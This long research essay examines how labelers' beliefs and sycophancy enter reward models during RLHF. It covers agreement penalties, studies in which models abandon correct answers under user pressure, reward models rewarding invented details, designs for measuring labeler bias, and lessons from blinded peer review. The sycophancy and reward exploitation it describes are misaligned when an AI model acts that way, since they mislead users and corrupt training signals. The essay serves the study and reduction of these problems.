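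Starling-RM was trained entirely on AI-generated preferences, and UltraRM on a mix of human and AI preferences. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that the lack of direct human bias might explain the difference, but note that the model that produced Starling-RM's labels was itself somewhat sycophantic. Starling-RM was also smaller, and may not have learned to recognize what flatters a user.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

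If the reward favors agreement with a false belief, developers could subtract something from the reward of every response that agrees. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty, λ, that stops training from increasing agreement:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

m<sub>1</sub> is the average of e<sup>βr</sup> among the starting model's agreeing responses, and m<sub>0</sub> is the same average among its correcting responses. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.32, which exactly cancels the reward gap and leaves the model at 30 percent agreement. If the reward already favors correction, the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that satisfy this limit, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model ordinary RLHF would have produced.

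The penalty doesn't correct the 30 percent of answers that already endorsed the mistake. It also differs from prompt to prompt, so calculating it would take a lot of computation, and it might not carry over to new prompts. As an alternative, Shapira and colleagues propose one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This would stop average agreement from rising, although agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others.

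Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement. Suppose the detector in the worked example misses one agreeing response in five. Those responses keep their full reward, so the model ends up agreeing about 44 percent of the time instead of 30. The missed responses also grow from a fifth of all agreeing responses to more than half. Training therefore favors whatever form of agreement the detector misses, such as repeating only the facts that support the user. Shapira and colleagues warn of this danger and add that neutrality can be hard to tell from soft endorsement.

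Developers would also need to know which beliefs are false, because the penalty applies only to those. A penalty on all agreement would penalize a model for correctly agreeing with a user that the earth is round. Developers can look up the answer to a trivia question, but they may have no agreed list of mistakes for disputed subjects, where labelers' beliefs are most likely to affect their choices. If developers share the labelers' misconception, they won't apply the penalty to it.

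Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried something similar. They used a probe, a small classifier that scores each response for sycophancy based on a reward model's internal activity. They found that a probe trained only on opinion questions would penalize any agreement, so they added examples in which the user was right. Subtracting the probe's score from the reward made the poem feedback less sycophantic under best-of-N selection with both UltraRM and Starling-RM. They caution that probes can be brittle, and they did not test whether the penalty would still work under full reinforcement learning.

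Mohsin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for agreement as one of five parts of the reward. To detect agreement, they used a language model to estimate whether a response implied the opinion the user was pressing. They also checked for evasive wording. The penalty could apply even when the evidence supported the user, but other parts of the reward encouraged following the evidence and staying close to the answer the model gave without pressure.

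Sycophancy fell in all five models that Mohsin and colleagues trained. Their own measures relied on the same kind of detector as the reward, so a separate test with unfamiliar forms of pressure, in which one type of sycophancy fell by as much as 17 points, is more convincing. Because they used all five parts together, these results support the general approach more than the specific penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived.

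### Where real training departs from the theory

The theorems assume unlimited labels, a reward model that can give each response to each prompt its own score, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited labels and use the same parameters for every prompt, so labels on one subject can affect scores on another. Training usually stops short of the optimum and can also exploit errors in the reward model unrelated to agreement. The percentages in the worked example illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for any actual model.

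The theory also takes the starting model as given, although much of its sycophancy may come from earlier training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through every stage of training. The study tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and validated people who asked for advice. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, the models were on average about as sycophantic as they were at the end.

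Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This does not contradict Shapira and colleagues, whose theorems predict an increase only where the reward favors agreement. A model's average sycophancy could also stay flat while it became more sycophantic about mistakes its labelers shared and less so about others. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that other AI models, already preference-trained, wrote many of the example answers. Earlier preference labels may therefore have influenced those answers.

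*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the idea that only mixed pairs matter. It studies OLMo 3's preference stage, which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In mixed pairs, where only one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was marked as better just 10.6 percent of the time. If only these pairs mattered, training should have made the model less willing to endorse mistakes. Instead, the model abandoned correct answers after a user objected 32 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training.

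Blank and colleagues trace most of this increase to the models that wrote the responses. For almost half the pairs, OLMo 3's developers had simply treated an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35 percent, and reversing the labels cut it to 0.6 percent. The trained model seems to have picked up the large model's tendency to give in, even though the answers contained no visible example of it.

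In a real model, thousands of small differences between neutral answers can together change how it responds to an objection. The theory does not account for this because it treats each prompt separately. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy, but sycophancy did not fall. Removing belief-confirming labels would address the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe, but the model could still give in to users for reasons unrelated to labelers' beliefs.

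## Measuring the bias in a labeling project

A project has to find out how common belief-confirming labels are before it can correct for them. It can rarely tell from its existing labels, so it needs an experiment like those on reviewers, with matched versions and labelers whose beliefs are known. It can run one by mixing prepared test pairs into labelers' ordinary work.

### Building the test pairs

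Suppose the topic is the minimum wage. The project writes two answers to a question about its effect on employment. Answer X describes a comparison of two neighboring counties, and answer Y describes one state before and after a wage increase. Each answer has two versions, one in which employment fell and one in which it rose by the same amount, with the same method, sample, caveats and tone. (A version in which nothing changed would bring in positive-outcome bias.)

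Some labelers compare an X that reports a fall with a Y that reports a rise, and for others the conclusions are swapped. If X is better written, it has that advantage in both versions. The measure of bias is how much more often labelers choose X when it reaches the conclusion they already hold than when it reaches the opposite one.

The project also needs errors of known size, so that it can compare their effect on the labels with the effect of belief. For example, X might state that researchers surveyed 400 restaurants, 250 in one county and 170 in the other. Those counts add up to 420, so the statement is wrong whatever happened to employment. The same error should appear equally often with each conclusion. In some pairs, both answers should reach the same conclusion and only one should contain the error, to test whether labelers notice mistakes when they don't have to choose a side.

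The closest existing template is the 2024 experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues. For each of eight political claims, they wrote three arguments in favor and three against, all 75 words long. On each side, one argument was good, one contained evidence against its own conclusion, and one relied on an authority's endorsement. They used published arguments and real statements by public figures. A project that uses invented studies instead has to tell labelers that they can't check the sources, because a conscientious labeler who looks up an invented study won't find it.

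A language model can write the matched versions, but somebody has to check them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, told their rewriting models to keep the length, style and tone of a response and to leave existing mistakes alone. They then showed another model pairs of original and rewritten responses and asked it to guess what had changed. A project could ask people with no view on the topic the same question. If they mention any difference besides the conclusion, the pair needs revising. These people should also choose X about equally often in both versions.

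Some pairs should cover subjects labelers have no stake in, such as how often to water a houseplant. If swapping the conclusions changes the labels on these pairs too, the cause is probably something other than belief, such as a preference for advice to do more rather than less.

### Recording beliefs and assigning pairs

The project should ask labelers for their position on each topic rather than their party. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded Americans' positions on 20 disputed issues and found that many people gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers. Views on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to where people stood overall. The seven-point scale that Deans-Browne and colleagues used would also let the project distinguish mild opinions from firm ones.

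Deciding when to ask labelers about their beliefs is harder. Labelers asked just before the task may think their beliefs are relevant to it, while those asked afterward may have changed their minds because of what they read. Asking in a separate session, some days away from the labeling and with unrelated questions included, reduces both problems. If that isn't practical, the project can ask half the labelers before and half after and check whether the results differ.

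The project should randomize which version each labeler sees, which response appears first, and the order of the pairs. In the basic test, the user's prompt states no opinion. To also measure whether labelers favor responses that agree with the user, the project can add prompts in which the user takes a randomly chosen side, so that the user's view is unrelated to the labeler's. The project must keep all test labels out of the training data because some of them reward responses with deliberate errors.

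### Estimating the bias

A logistic regression can then separate the influences on each choice:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_Q\,\Delta Q + \beta_M\,\Delta M + \beta_L\,\Delta L + \beta_P + u$$

The left side is the log-odds that a labeler prefers response A, which is shown first.

- ΔQ is the difference in quality, measured as the number of seeded errors in B minus the number in A.
- ΔM is the difference in match with the labeler's belief. It is the number of steps, from −3 to 3, by which the labeler leans toward A's conclusion and away from B's, and it is 0 if both reach the same conclusion.
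- ΔL is the difference in length.
- β<sub>P</sub> is the general pull of the first position.
- u is the labeler's own departure from that general pull.

This extends the Bradley-Terry model that Sharma and colleagues fitted to real responses by adding labelers' beliefs.

The position term matters most for AI judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60 percent of the time, although the order was random. People chose it almost exactly half the time. Claude's tendency would give a β<sub>P</sub> of about −0.4.

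The ratio β<sub>M</sub>/β<sub>Q</sub> expresses the bias in units of quality. If β<sub>Q</sub> is 0.8 per error and β<sub>M</sub> is 0.2 per step of belief, one step offsets a quarter of an error, and the firmest possible belief offsets three quarters. With length and position equal, a neutral labeler would choose a response with one error over an error-free response 31 percent of the time. A labeler with the firmest belief would do so 45 percent of the time if the flawed response confirmed that belief.

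Unlike β<sub>M</sub> alone, the ratio can be used to compare a tired group of labelers with a fresh one. Careless labelers choose more randomly, which shrinks both coefficients but leaves their ratio roughly unchanged. The ratio can't be used to compare two tests with different errors. For example, in the data from Deans-Browne and colleagues, one step of belief moved an argument's rating by about 0.33 points on a six-point scale. That was 41 percent of the gap between good and inconsistent arguments, but 22 percent of the gap between good arguments and appeals to authority.

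β<sub>M</sub> is the more useful figure for estimating the effect on the reward model. If labelers lean one step toward a conclusion on average, a β<sub>M</sub> of 0.2 gives that conclusion a reward advantage of roughly 0.2. If their beliefs balance out, the advantage disappears, however large the ratio is.

The project needs labelers on both sides of each topic. If they all hold the same belief, nobody can tell whether they prefer a version of the text because it confirms that belief or because it has some real merit. With labelers on both sides, the regression can include a term for the text's conclusion, which accounts for any advantage that labelers see in one version regardless of their beliefs.

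#### A public dataset that nearly fits

Stray and colleagues have released data that would suit part of this analysis. Each of their 7,434 participants gave a position on four of the 20 issues and rated one randomly chosen AI response on each. Approval, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged about 0.75 when a response argued for the participant's side and 0.48 when it argued for the other. The gap was 0.27 for both the liberal and the conservative sides, or about one step on the original five-point scale. Better writing on one side can't explain the gap, because the two groups preferred opposite responses.

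Asking about fairness instead of approval did not make people much more impartial. Participants rated a one-sided response that favored them as at least as fair as a balanced one.

The data contain no seeded errors, so researchers can't calculate the ratio from them. The participants also rated responses one at a time, and "I approve of this AI response" invites personal opinion more than a question about reasoning would. But the prompts came from Reddit posts that ranged from strongly for to strongly against each policy, so researchers could use the same data to test whether people also favor responses that side with the user.

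### Leniency and the ability to spot errors

Belief can distort ratings in two ways that call for different remedies. A labeler who agrees with an answer may notice its flaws and forgive them, or may not notice them at all. Signal detection theory, a method from perception research, separates the two. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains that the theory assumes people say "yes" when an item seems strong enough to pass an internal threshold. They can lower this threshold without getting worse at telling strong items from weak ones.

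For this analysis, labelers have to judge single responses, for example by marking the reasoning as acceptable or not. H is the share of sound responses they accept, and F is the share of flawed ones. The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* uses the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

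A higher d′ means a better ability to tell sound from flawed, and a lower c means more leniency. These invented results show how the two kinds of bias would look:

| | Conclusion | Sound responses accepted | Flawed responses accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Welcome | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| | Unwelcome | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Missed errors | Welcome | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0.00 |
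| | Unwelcome | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

In the leniency example, d′ is practically the same for welcome and unwelcome conclusions, although the gap between sound and flawed responses is 30 percentage points for welcome conclusions and 40 for unwelcome ones. Comparing only those gaps would wrongly suggest that labelers were worse at spotting flaws in answers they liked. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) discusses earlier work suggesting that this kind of arithmetic produced some well-known findings about belief and logic.

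The choice of method can change the answer in real data too. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann analyzed the same ratings with a linear model and a signal detection analysis. The linear model gave no evidence that belief affected people's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. The signal detection analysis unexpectedly suggested that this ability increased with the strength of their beliefs. A project team should choose its analysis before seeing the labels.

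Research on news headlines points mostly to leniency. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people were more likely to call a headline true if it suited their ideology, but there was no clear difference in how well they told true headlines from false ones. But headlines are quick to read and contain no reasoning to check. Mahoney's accidental error and the antibiotic experiment suggest that belief or disappointment can also affect how carefully people check.

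Ordinary preference labels can provide part of this information. When both responses reach the same conclusion and only one contains an error, leniency toward the conclusion helps them equally, so the share of these pairs in which the labeler picks the sound response directly measures the ability to spot errors. A project can compare that share for welcome and unwelcome conclusions. With single ratings, it can fit everything in one regression, as *Susceptibility to online misinformation* did with 256,337 judgments from 11,561 people.

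### How many labels the test needs

If labelers choose X 52.5 percent of the time when they welcome its conclusion and 47.5 percent of the time when they don't, their beliefs change a net five labels in every hundred. If all the labelers shared the same belief, even this small bias would give the welcome answer a reward advantage of about 0.10. At the optimization strength of 5 from the earlier examples, that advantage would raise a model's rate of giving the answer from 30 to 41 percent.

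For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of labels in each arm of the experiment is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.525 \times 0.475 + 0.475 \times 0.525]}{(0.525 - 0.475)^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

One arm sees X with the welcome conclusion and the other sees it with the unwelcome one. The formula assumes that every label is independent, as if each came from a different person. Labels from the same person tend to resemble each other, so the project has to multiply n by the design effect, the correction for clustered samples that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to groups of labelers:

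$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same person. With 20 labels each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, which raises the total to about 4,550 labels per arm, or 228 people. The correlation is an assumption, and a small pilot would give a better estimate.

| Share choosing X (welcome, unwelcome) | Independent labels per arm | Labels per arm at 20 per person | People per arm |
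|---|---|---|---|
| 51%, 49% | 9,810 | 28,440 | 1,420 |
| 52.5%, 47.5% | 1,570 | 4,550 | 228 |
| 55%, 45% | 390 | 1,130 | 57 |
| 60%, 40% | 95 | 275 | 14 |

Adding people helps much more than collecting extra labels from the same people. If each person gave 100 labels instead of 20, the project would still need 171 people per arm, and no number of labels per person would bring that below about 157.

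Giving each labeler a mixture of welcome and unwelcome conclusions is more efficient, because fixed habits such as favoring the first response then cancel within each person. It doesn't remove the correlation caused by some labelers being more partisan than others. In any design, labelers with no opinion on a topic add almost nothing to the estimate for it, so a project where half have no opinion needs about twice as many labelers. It should also allow for exclusions, since Deans-Browne and colleagues dropped 34 of their 187 participants for failing attention checks.

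At a dollar a label, the bottom of the usual range Lambert gives, two arms of 4,550 labels each would cost $9,100. A small project may be able to afford only a test that detects large biases. Such a project should report the range of effects consistent with its data and not treat a nonsignificant result as proof of fairness.

### Tools that already exist

#### Asking the same question twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), propose checking whether labelers give the same answer when a question is repeated on different occasions or reworded without changing its meaning. In one public dataset, the same labeler rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, a labeler gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100 and a reworded version a rating of 0.

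The simplest version of the check repeats 5 to 8 percent of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that this adds 5 to 10 percent to the cost. Including reworded items raises the added cost to between 15 and 25 percent. A full study, with a second round of labeling one or two weeks later and interviews about how people understood the instructions, adds at least 50 percent.

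Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. These annotators' harm ratings averaged 13 points below those of the more consistent half. The researchers report no comparison with removing the same number of annotators at random, and they say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

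Consistency is a poor test for belief-confirming labels. Someone who always chooses the answer that blames the minimum wage will give the same label every time. Filtering out inconsistent labelers could increase the share of such labels, if people with firm opinions are more consistent than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' politics, demographics and psychological traits predicted almost none of their inconsistency, but they did not examine how strongly people felt about each topic. They acknowledge that repeated questions can't identify a labeler who understands "helpful" differently from others and applies that meaning reliably.

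Testing a model only on strong preferences carries a similar risk. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68 percent of the time. The researchers then tested their models only on comparisons where people had called one response "much better", because those labels were more consistent. On a disputed topic, the strongest preferences may come from the labelers with the strongest views.

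#### Changing one feature of a response

Wang and colleagues audit reward models with counterfactual pairs, meaning two responses that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. They measure the reward model's bias toward a feature as the average difference in reward between the response that has it and the one that does not:

$$\text{bias strength} = \text{average of } \big[r(\text{with feature}) - r(\text{without})\big]$$

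Models from three companies do the rewriting, so one model's habits are less likely to explain the result. The method found odd preferences in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model. On questions about politics, it gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. On questions about events that never happened, adding plausible invented details raised the reward by 2.52, which corresponds to a 93 percent preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, preferred the embellished version only 16 percent of the time.

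A project can run its minimum wage pairs through a reward model in the same way. This takes minutes and requires no labelers, but it measures only which conclusion the reward model scores higher. As the Llama and Gemma experiments showed, that difference may come from the base model rather than the labels.

The automatic search is less suitable than the pairs. Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias only if the reward model favors it and the judge doesn't, so the search would miss a political belief that both models learned in training. They also steer the search away from features that require major rewriting, and changing a conclusion often does.

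#### Auditing for labelers' moods

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit, not yet run, to detect the effects of distress among labelers. They suspect that strained labelers reward immediate, unconditional reassurance. The audit would give models 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases, and measure features such as how early a response offers validation. A pattern that appeared only on distressing prompts would fit their hypothesis better than a general increase in warmth would. Neutral topics provide the same kind of comparison in the belief test.

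Their planned pilot compares three stages of Tülu 3's training and only tests whether the measurements work. Researchers can't tell from a slanted model who or what slanted it. To link a pattern to labelers' moods or beliefs, they would need records of individual labelers or an experiment that changed the labelers' working conditions.

### Why agreement between labelers is not enough

Labelers who share a belief can look fair because they agree often, even though they give the reward model the most lopsided labels. Suppose two responses are equally good, and each labeler chooses the one that matches their belief 90 percent of the time. Two labelers who share a belief will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while two with opposite beliefs will agree 18 percent of the time. In a group divided evenly between the two beliefs, average agreement is 50 percent, the same as for unbiased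 labelers who choose by tossing a coin.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, as Mahoney's figures showed. Both high and low agreement depend on who the raters are and what they are rating.

Filtering labelers by agreement can make bias harder to detect. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) collected judgments from six people and left out the one who agreed least with the rest (0.49, compared with 0.56 among the others). That person may well have been careless, but on a topic where five labelers share a belief and one does not, the same rule would remove the only labeler whose choices could expose the bias.

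Testing the reward model on labels it hasn't seen doesn't solve this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the test labels come from the same group, they contain the same bias, and a reward model that has learned it will score well.

AI judges can agree even more closely. *Same question, different history* (2026) used two AI annotators to code which claimants a response credited, and they agreed on 98.4 percent of 190,607 decisions. Its precautions included balancing the order of the claimants and never letting a model code its own answers. Agreement that high on a task with fairly clear answers rules out random error, but both models could still share an assumption learned from similar text. On ordinary preferences, the three models in *Automated Concept Discovery* agreed with each other about 80 percent of the time and with people about 70 percent, so they seem to share some tastes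 that people don't.

### What remains hard

The test covers only beliefs that somebody thought to ask about. Labelers may also have views on survey research, a company or a style of parenting, and their views on one issue are a poor guide to their views on another. If certain labelers keep making the same choices after the regression has accounted for quality, length, position and known beliefs, they probably share something else, though it won't be clear what. A belief that every labeler holds is even harder to find, because there is nobody to compare them with.

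Labelers may guess the purpose of the test pairs. One reviewer in the homeopathy experiment nearly guessed what it was testing, and labelers who share an office or an online forum could easily discuss the pairs with each other. A labeler who suspects a test of political bias may overcorrect by favoring the other side. Spreading 20 test pairs among several hundred ordinary ones makes suspicion less likely, and the project can check whether labelers' first few test pairs give the same result as later ones. Deans-Browne and colleagues also mention, somewhat reassuringly, that the effect of belief survived in an earlier version of their experiment that was very open about its procedure.

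Privacy may be the biggest practical obstacle. Unlike people on a survey site, a contractor may not feel free to refuse when the client asks for their views on abortion, and may worry about losing work over the answer. Some will lie or choose the midpoint, which would make the bias look smaller. An outside researcher could keep the answers and give the project only the coefficients, as long as the groups are large enough that no individual can be identified. Testing volunteers instead would avoid the problem, but they may not resemble the people who label the data.

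Finally, some conclusions can't be swapped without changing the quality of the answer. An answer that the earth is round has no equally good counterpart that says it is flat, because the second answer needs false evidence. The regression's term for the conclusion can absorb a difference in quality that everyone notices, but not one that only one side notices. A pharmacist who rejects an answer that recommends an overdose and a layperson who accepts it differ in both belief and knowledge, and the regression would count the pharmacist's expertise as bias. For questions with a known answer, a project is better off comparing the labels with that answer and using swapped pairs only for questions on which the evidence is divided.

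## Hiding the conclusion, the author or the user's view

A rater can't favor a conclusion they haven't seen. According to *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a chapter in the textbook *Evaluating What Works*, Mahoney recommended in a 1976 book that reviewers judge manuscripts only on their relevance and method, and that journals publish the good ones whatever their results. Journals have since tried two versions of this. In results-blind review, authors submit a manuscript without the results. In a Registered Report, reviewers judge the study before anyone has collected the data.

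Labeling projects could borrow the idea, but a model's response is harder than a paper to divide into method and result.

### Reviewing a study before it has results

Chris Chambers, an editor at the journal *Cortex*, introduced Registered Reports there in 2013. Over 300 journals have adopted them, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

The review has two stages. Authors first submit their question, any preliminary evidence and their proposed method. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method could answer it, and they can still suggest changes because nobody has run the study. If the plan passes, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. Once the study is finished, reviewers check only whether the authors followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered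 Reports*, explain that reviewers may not then reopen the theory, hypotheses or method, and that editors may not reject the paper because of its results. A reviewer who dislikes the finding therefore can't mark down the design, as some of Mahoney's reviewers seem to have done.

Registered Reports contain far fewer positive findings than ordinary papers. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44 percent of the Registered Reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

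Scheel and colleagues found the ordinary papers in that comparison by searching for phrases like "test the hypothesis", and did not match them to the Registered Reports by journal or topic. A doctoral thesis by O'Mahony (2023), *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, compared 140 Registered Reports with 241 ordinary papers from the same journals and period, on topics as similar as possible. On average, the results at least partly supported 46 percent of the hypotheses in a Registered Report and 78 percent of those in an ordinary paper. That gap is 32 percentage points, compared with 52 in the earlier study. The closer matching may not be the only reason for the smaller gap, because O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis, not just the first, and authors may tend to put their most successful one first.

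Authors choose the format, so neither gap measures how biased reviewers are. Researchers may pick a Registered Report for an idea they doubt, since it guarantees that a journal will publish a null result. In the ordinary format, they may not write up null results, or may keep analyzing the data until they find a significant result. Van Lent and colleagues found that medical journals accepted positive and negative drug trials at almost the same rate. If psychology journals are similar, authors account for more of each gap than reviewers do.

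Announcing a plan in advance may not be enough to produce this change. In preregistration, researchers deposit a dated plan before the study, but the journal usually still decides after seeing the results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that had no such plan, and did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered ones. That fits the view that the timing of the journal's decision matters more than the plan, although here too researchers had chosen for themselves whether to preregister.

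Early review may also improve the research. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study by Soderberg and colleagues, in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers. Half the comparison papers shared lead authors with the Registered Reports, and half were on similar topics in the same journals. Each rater assessed one paper of each type, scoring eight criteria, including the rigor of the method, before reading the results. They scored seven more after reading the results and discussion, and another four after the title and abstract.

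Registered Reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria, substantially so for the rigor of the method and analysis and slightly for the novelty of the question. According to *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine*, the raters did not know which papers were Registered Reports. But nobody had randomly assigned studies to a format, so the advantage may reflect careful researchers' preference for Registered Reports. Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a randomized trial to test this. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review presented at a conference on improving psychology, still found the evidence limited and called for more research, particularly on the reviewing process.

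Smaller trials have tested results-blind review of manuscripts. *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) reports that *Comparative Political Studies* invited manuscripts that did not mention their results in 2015 and published three. One had null results and another had some null results, Findley explained in Retraction Watch's *We’re blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?* (2016), and neither the referees nor the editors knew this when they decided. Three papers are too few to establish a trend. *BMC Psychology* let authors opt in to a similar process, which Button, Clark and colleagues ran to see whether a randomized trial was feasible. At the time of an early report, 28 percent of authors were willing to take part, and Button and colleagues found acceptance rates and review times no worse than the journal's averages. The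 journal has since closed the trial and no longer offers this kind of review.

#### What these comparisons leave out

None of these comparisons measured what the reviewers believed. A "positive" result supports the authors' hypothesis, which a reviewer may not share, so this is more evidence about positive-outcome bias than about confirmation bias. Mahoney's 14 reviewers who saw no results don't help much either, because he didn't vary reviewers' beliefs, only what they saw.

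The best evidence about belief is still Celniker's finding that it influenced ratings of the method less when the results were hidden. *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?* (2026) reports a similar result for science journalism. In its experiment, 413 people, mostly journalists and journalism academics, gave their opinions on three disputed psychological effects and then rated their interest in reporting on real studies. People who saw the results rated studies that agreed with their opinions 0.18 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than studies that disagreed. People who did not see the results rated the studies that agreed with them 0.11 points lower.

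The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.03), though neither preference was significant by itself. The researchers had also told the people who did not see results to judge each study by its design, so this instruction may have caused part of the difference.

### Masking the authors

Many journals hide the authors' names from reviewers. This addresses bias toward prestigious authors but not bias toward findings that reviewers already believe, because reviewers can still see what the paper found. Mahoney's manuscript named no authors, and the ratings still changed with the results.

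Masking has a modest record even as a remedy for prestige bias. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined randomized trials from biomedical journals. Across six comparisons, hiding authors' names and affiliations did not affect the quality of the reviews or how often reviewers recommended rejection. Masking could still have made the decisions fairer, because helping unknown authors and hurting famous ones equally would leave the overall rejection rate unchanged.

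In labeling, the equivalent of hiding the author is hiding which model or kind of writer produced each response. That would help with AI judges like those in *The Silent Judge*, which preferred responses labeled as human. It would not stop labelers from favoring responses that match their own opinions.

### Hiding the final answer

A project could cut the final answer from both responses and ask labelers which one is better reasoned. If labelers can't infer the missing answers, they can't favor the response that agrees with them or the one that agrees with the user.

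Raters can usually tell what a response concludes even when its conclusion is hidden. Researchers mostly describe a method that would be the same whatever they found, but a model's reasoning is an argument for its conclusion. A response that concludes that a higher minimum wage reduces employment will have mentioned closed restaurants and shorter shifts long before its last sentence. Hiding the conclusion works better for material that would read the same either way, such as the description of a study's sample or the setup of a calculation.

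Labelers who can't see the conclusion also can't check whether it follows from the rest of the response. A response that carefully weighs mixed evidence for four paragraphs and then says the question is settled would look excellent to them.

A gentler version delays the answer instead of removing it. Labelers first score the reasoning. After the software locks that score, they see the answers and make an overall choice. Soderberg's raters worked in roughly this order. Locking guards against the halo effect that Mahoney suspected, because labelers can't change the score to fit their overall choice.

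Locking the scores doesn't protect the overall choice, which the labeler makes after seeing the answer. If developers train the reward model only on that choice, the labeler's belief can still influence the model, and the locked scores have no effect. Something similar may happen to papers after publication. O’Mahony found that papers with more supported hypotheses tended to receive more citations, among both Registered Reports and ordinary papers.

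The project therefore has to use the locked scores, either as a separate label for reasoning or to look for reversals. Suppose labelers make 1,000 comparisons, and in 120 they score one response's reasoning higher but choose the other once they see the answers. If 90 of those reversals favor the labeler's own belief and 30 go against it, belief is a likely cause of many of them. Some reversals may still be correct, like the pharmacist's rejection of a well-written answer with a dangerous dose.

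AI companies rarely publish their labeling screens, so some may already work this way. Celniker's experiments give reason for optimism about judging a study's method, but his participants read about research, where the result is easy to remove.

### Removing the user's opinion

Labelers who don't know the user's view can't favor a response because it agrees with the user. For the prompt "I'm sure a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Am I right?", they would see only "Does a higher minimum wage reduce employment?" Their own beliefs can still determine the label, much as party allegiance affected ratings in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall.

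Deleting one sentence often isn't enough to hide the user's view. Shapira and colleagues count a stance as part of the prompt even when the user only implies it, as in "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" They add that users can reveal a stance gradually over a conversation. A project would then have to edit the earlier messages too. The responses can also reveal the user's view, for instance by opening with "You're right".

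Törnberg and Schimmel argued that AI judges may infer what an anonymous user wants to hear. An AI judge could therefore still favor answers that fit the user's presumed views, even after the user's stated opinion is removed.

The project then has to decide which prompt to use in training. If the reward model is also trained on the edited prompt, its training includes no examples of users with opinions, and how it scores answers to those users will depend on whatever it learned elsewhere. Attaching the label to the original prompt is more useful because it trains the reward model to prefer the same answer whatever the user thinks.

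If the user's view is hidden, the labeler can't see the mistake that the response was supposed to correct. They can't judge whether the correction was clear or needlessly harsh, and may mark down a helpful explanation of the user's error as a digression.

Researchers often write test questions without a user opinion, as in the political survey, but this doesn't show what removing opinions from real prompts would do. A project team could test this by showing the user's opinion to some labelers and hiding it from others as they compare the same responses. If the opinion doesn't change their choices, there is no reason to remove it.

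### Giving the pair to someone else

Removing the user's opinion is pointless when users label the answers to their own prompts, because they remember what they think. The project has to find another labeler, which would also break the link that the untested author-coupling conjecture depends on.

But a stranger may hold the same mistaken belief, or may side with the user anyway, as people seemed to do in Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes.

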